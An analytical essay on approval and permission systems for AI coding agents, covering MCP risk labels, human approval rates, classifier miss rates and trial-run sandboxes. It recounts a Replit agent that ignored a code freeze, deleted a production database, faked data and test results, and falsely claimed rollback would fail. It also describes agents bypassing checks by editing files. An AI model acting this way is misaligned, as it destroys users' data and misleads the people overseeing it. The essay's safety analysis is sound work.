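In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). A "code and action freeze" was also in force. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page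 dates the incident to 18 July and adds that the agent had produced fake data and invented test results.

The agent then stated that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand anyway. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that also undid database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. It also separated each app's development database from the production database that serves real users, a change that was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* appeared. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent can read the production database through a copy but can't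 change the production database itself.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act does not include software development among its eight areas, so it would not put a coding agent in the high-risk tier. That seems right for most of what such an agent does, since a programmer can rewrite a bad page layout. But the harm came from one deletion, which a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would list as an unsafe control action.

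Replit's main remedy was to take away the agent's access, which works even if the command is rated wrongly. Ratings matter more when an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job, as the payment company's agent might if it had to correct customers' records.

### Labels that the supplier writes

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to databases, calendars and other services. A tool's supplier may attach four yes-or-no labels to it. The standard's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains what the labels mean and what an application should assume when one is missing.

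| Label | Meaning | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may remove or replace things, not just add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems | Yes |

An application might skip the permission prompt for a tool labeled read-only and show a warning for one labeled destructive. Because the label applies to the whole tool rather than to each action, a deletion tool has the same rating whether the agent is about to delete a scratch file or a table of customers.

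The supplier rates its own tool, much as a provider does under the AI Act, but does not have to document its reasons or register the result. It also has a motive to call the tool safe, because users then see fewer prompts. Applications following the standard therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted supplier. The standard's cautious defaults also help, because a supplier gains nothing by omitting labels if applications follow those defaults.

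Many suppliers leave these labels out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% had no labels and only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. One publisher, which labels all its tools, supplied 45% of the total. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its random sample had no labels.

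Most applications ignore the labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits. By default, 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and in 39 a "destructive" label made no difference. The researchers also estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Application developers and tool suppliers tend to leave confirmation to each other. One supplier explains in its notes that its server skips confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

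Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool not labelled safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, the supplier had labelled the tool safe. Some of those labels may be accurate, because the researchers' method counted some reversible actions as destructive. The change would also produce many more needless prompts. Among tools that had looked dangerous but turned out not to be, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

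### What people approve

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally asked its users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

The second article describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused only 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate AI model that approves or blocks actions, stopped 937 of them (89%).

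The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the drop in the testers' attention during the study is harder to attribute to these limitations. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The results also suggest that pairing the classifier with an inattentive human would help little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%. If the two kinds of error were independent, the testers would have been expected to refuse about 16.

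Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. Such a rule moves a whole class of actions into the lowest tier without making them safer.

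### How often classifiers are wrong

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier replaces most prompts. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

- The agent may read and search files without a check.
- It may also edit files inside the project, because programmers can review those changes later.
- Everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), goes to the classifier.

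The classifier's fast first stage lets most actions through, and a slower second stage reasons about the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

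Independent tests with vaguer instructions produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The requests often left the exact targets unclear, and an answer key specified which ones the agent could touch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code.

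| Test | Bad actions in the sample | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1,053 | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, classifier on the same commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% of 111 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 37% of 52 |
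| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 | 93% | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 31% of 49 |

The rows are not directly comparable because "bad" means clearly dangerous in the first two rows and outside the answer key in the last four. Ji and colleagues emphasize that they designed their tasks as a stress test and that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure.

Of the 253 actions in the test that changed something, 36.8% were file edits that the classifier never saw. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent sometimes got the same result by editing a file, which put the action in a lower tier. The agent was not trying to evade the check.

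Much of the high miss rate comes from the answer key. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets without saying whose. Under the key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the classifier had no way to infer that limit. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 bad actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When they added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted those actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the classifiers blocked fewer good actions. Stronger models did not consistently help. One appeared to, but only because it refused to answer and the product counts a refusal as a block.

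In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) reports a similar effect on 2,643 invented tool calls labelled against 28 rules. When given examples of what each rule did and did not cover, all 23 models caught more violations, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, but the result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues. A classifier needs to know what the user has allowed as well as what the command does.

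### The same command can be harmless or ruinous

Even a clear scope doesn't determine what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers use to remove temporary files. The command follows instructions stored in the project. In one project these delete only files that the computer can recreate, and in another they delete the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the command must give it the same rating in both projects.

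Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A model then compares the recorded effects with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also damaged a file, and on 102 harmless versions of the same tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. The system wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. The record of effects reduced both missed harm and wrongful blocking. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

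The trial run works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Nobody can take back an email or be sure of recovering a payment, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network during the trial run. The payment company's agent would need a simulated bank for its trial run, and the one in that example never replied late, so the double charge would probably have passed this check too.

### Harmless actions can add up to harm

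Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at once. Each booking succeeds and is within the budget, so a rater who looked at either one alone would find nothing wrong, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel, and the traveller is left with a non-refundable flight.

The same problem affects security. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on what else the agent can do in that session. Reading private data and sending a message may each be routine, but an agent that can do both could reveal something confidential, and four labels on each tool can't express that risk.

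Existing checks only partly address harm split across several actions. Anthropic has its classifier treat commands joined in one line as a single action, so the agent can't get a lower rating by splitting an action into parts within that line. Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used includes harm deliberately spread over several commands that each look harmless. The European Commission's draft guidelines count linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, but MCP has no similar rule for linked actions.

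### Longer runs and irreversible steps

Reviewing every action becomes less practical as agents work for longer. If an agent asks for approval 300 times and its user spends ten seconds on each prompt, the prompts take

300 × 10 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that the user would notice few dangerous commands after the first 50 prompts. The classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, so it would wrongly block about one of 300 harmless actions, and the agent can usually find another way to continue. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the default on every plan.

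Agents are also taking more actions that need checking. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that change outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Checking each action can stop a single step that nobody can undo. Anthropic reports that its classifier stopped an agent in the company's own systems from deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of AI chips. The company also examined user sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

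A classifier that misses some dangerous actions is also more likely to let one through over a long run. At a miss rate of 17%, four dangerous attempts give about an even chance that at least one gets through, if the misses are independent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible if they review only a few changes, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on their review if they see hundreds.

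### Rating by reversibility or by the whole sequence

Asking a person only about actions that are hard to undo can keep the number of prompts down. Anthropic used reversibility to grade harm in the flagged sessions. On its ten-point scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. MCP's "destructive" label is less precise, because it doesn't separate moving a file to the trash from erasing it permanently.

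But reversibility can't be the only test. When Yang and colleagues told Codex's classifier the permitted scope, it still approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. For 15 of them, its reasons included the action being reversible, limited or small. Deleting a colleague's files is wrong even if a backup exists, and the colleague may not notice in time to use it. Rollback also helps only people who know that it works, and the agent had given Lemkin false information about that.

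Trofimov and Novikov propose that tools declare more than one risk label. A tool's supplier would state whether a caller can check if an action took effect, how to reverse the action, and whether it can be held provisionally. The agent booking the trip could then place a temporary hold on the flight and the hotel, add up the prices, and confirm only if the total fits the budget. Trofimov and Novikov would judge the whole sequence by whether the effects that remain at the end match the intended outcome. Suppliers would still write these declarations themselves, so a false claim that a booking was refundable would cause the same problem as a false "read-only" label.

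An application could also change its ratings during a session. The Model Context Protocol blog suggests requiring stricter approval once the agent has read material from an untrusted source. The agent might then send a message automatically at the start of a session but need a person's approval to send the same message later.

People may also be better at judging a plan than a long series of commands. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste or design, so the gap doesn't measure attention to safety. Still, a user who approves a plan could also state its limits, and the classifier could check each action against them. None of the three agents that Yang and colleagues tested proposed a forbidden action in 384 repeated tasks with the scope written out.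 But the researchers had copied those limits from the answer key and did not test whether ordinary users would think to write them down.
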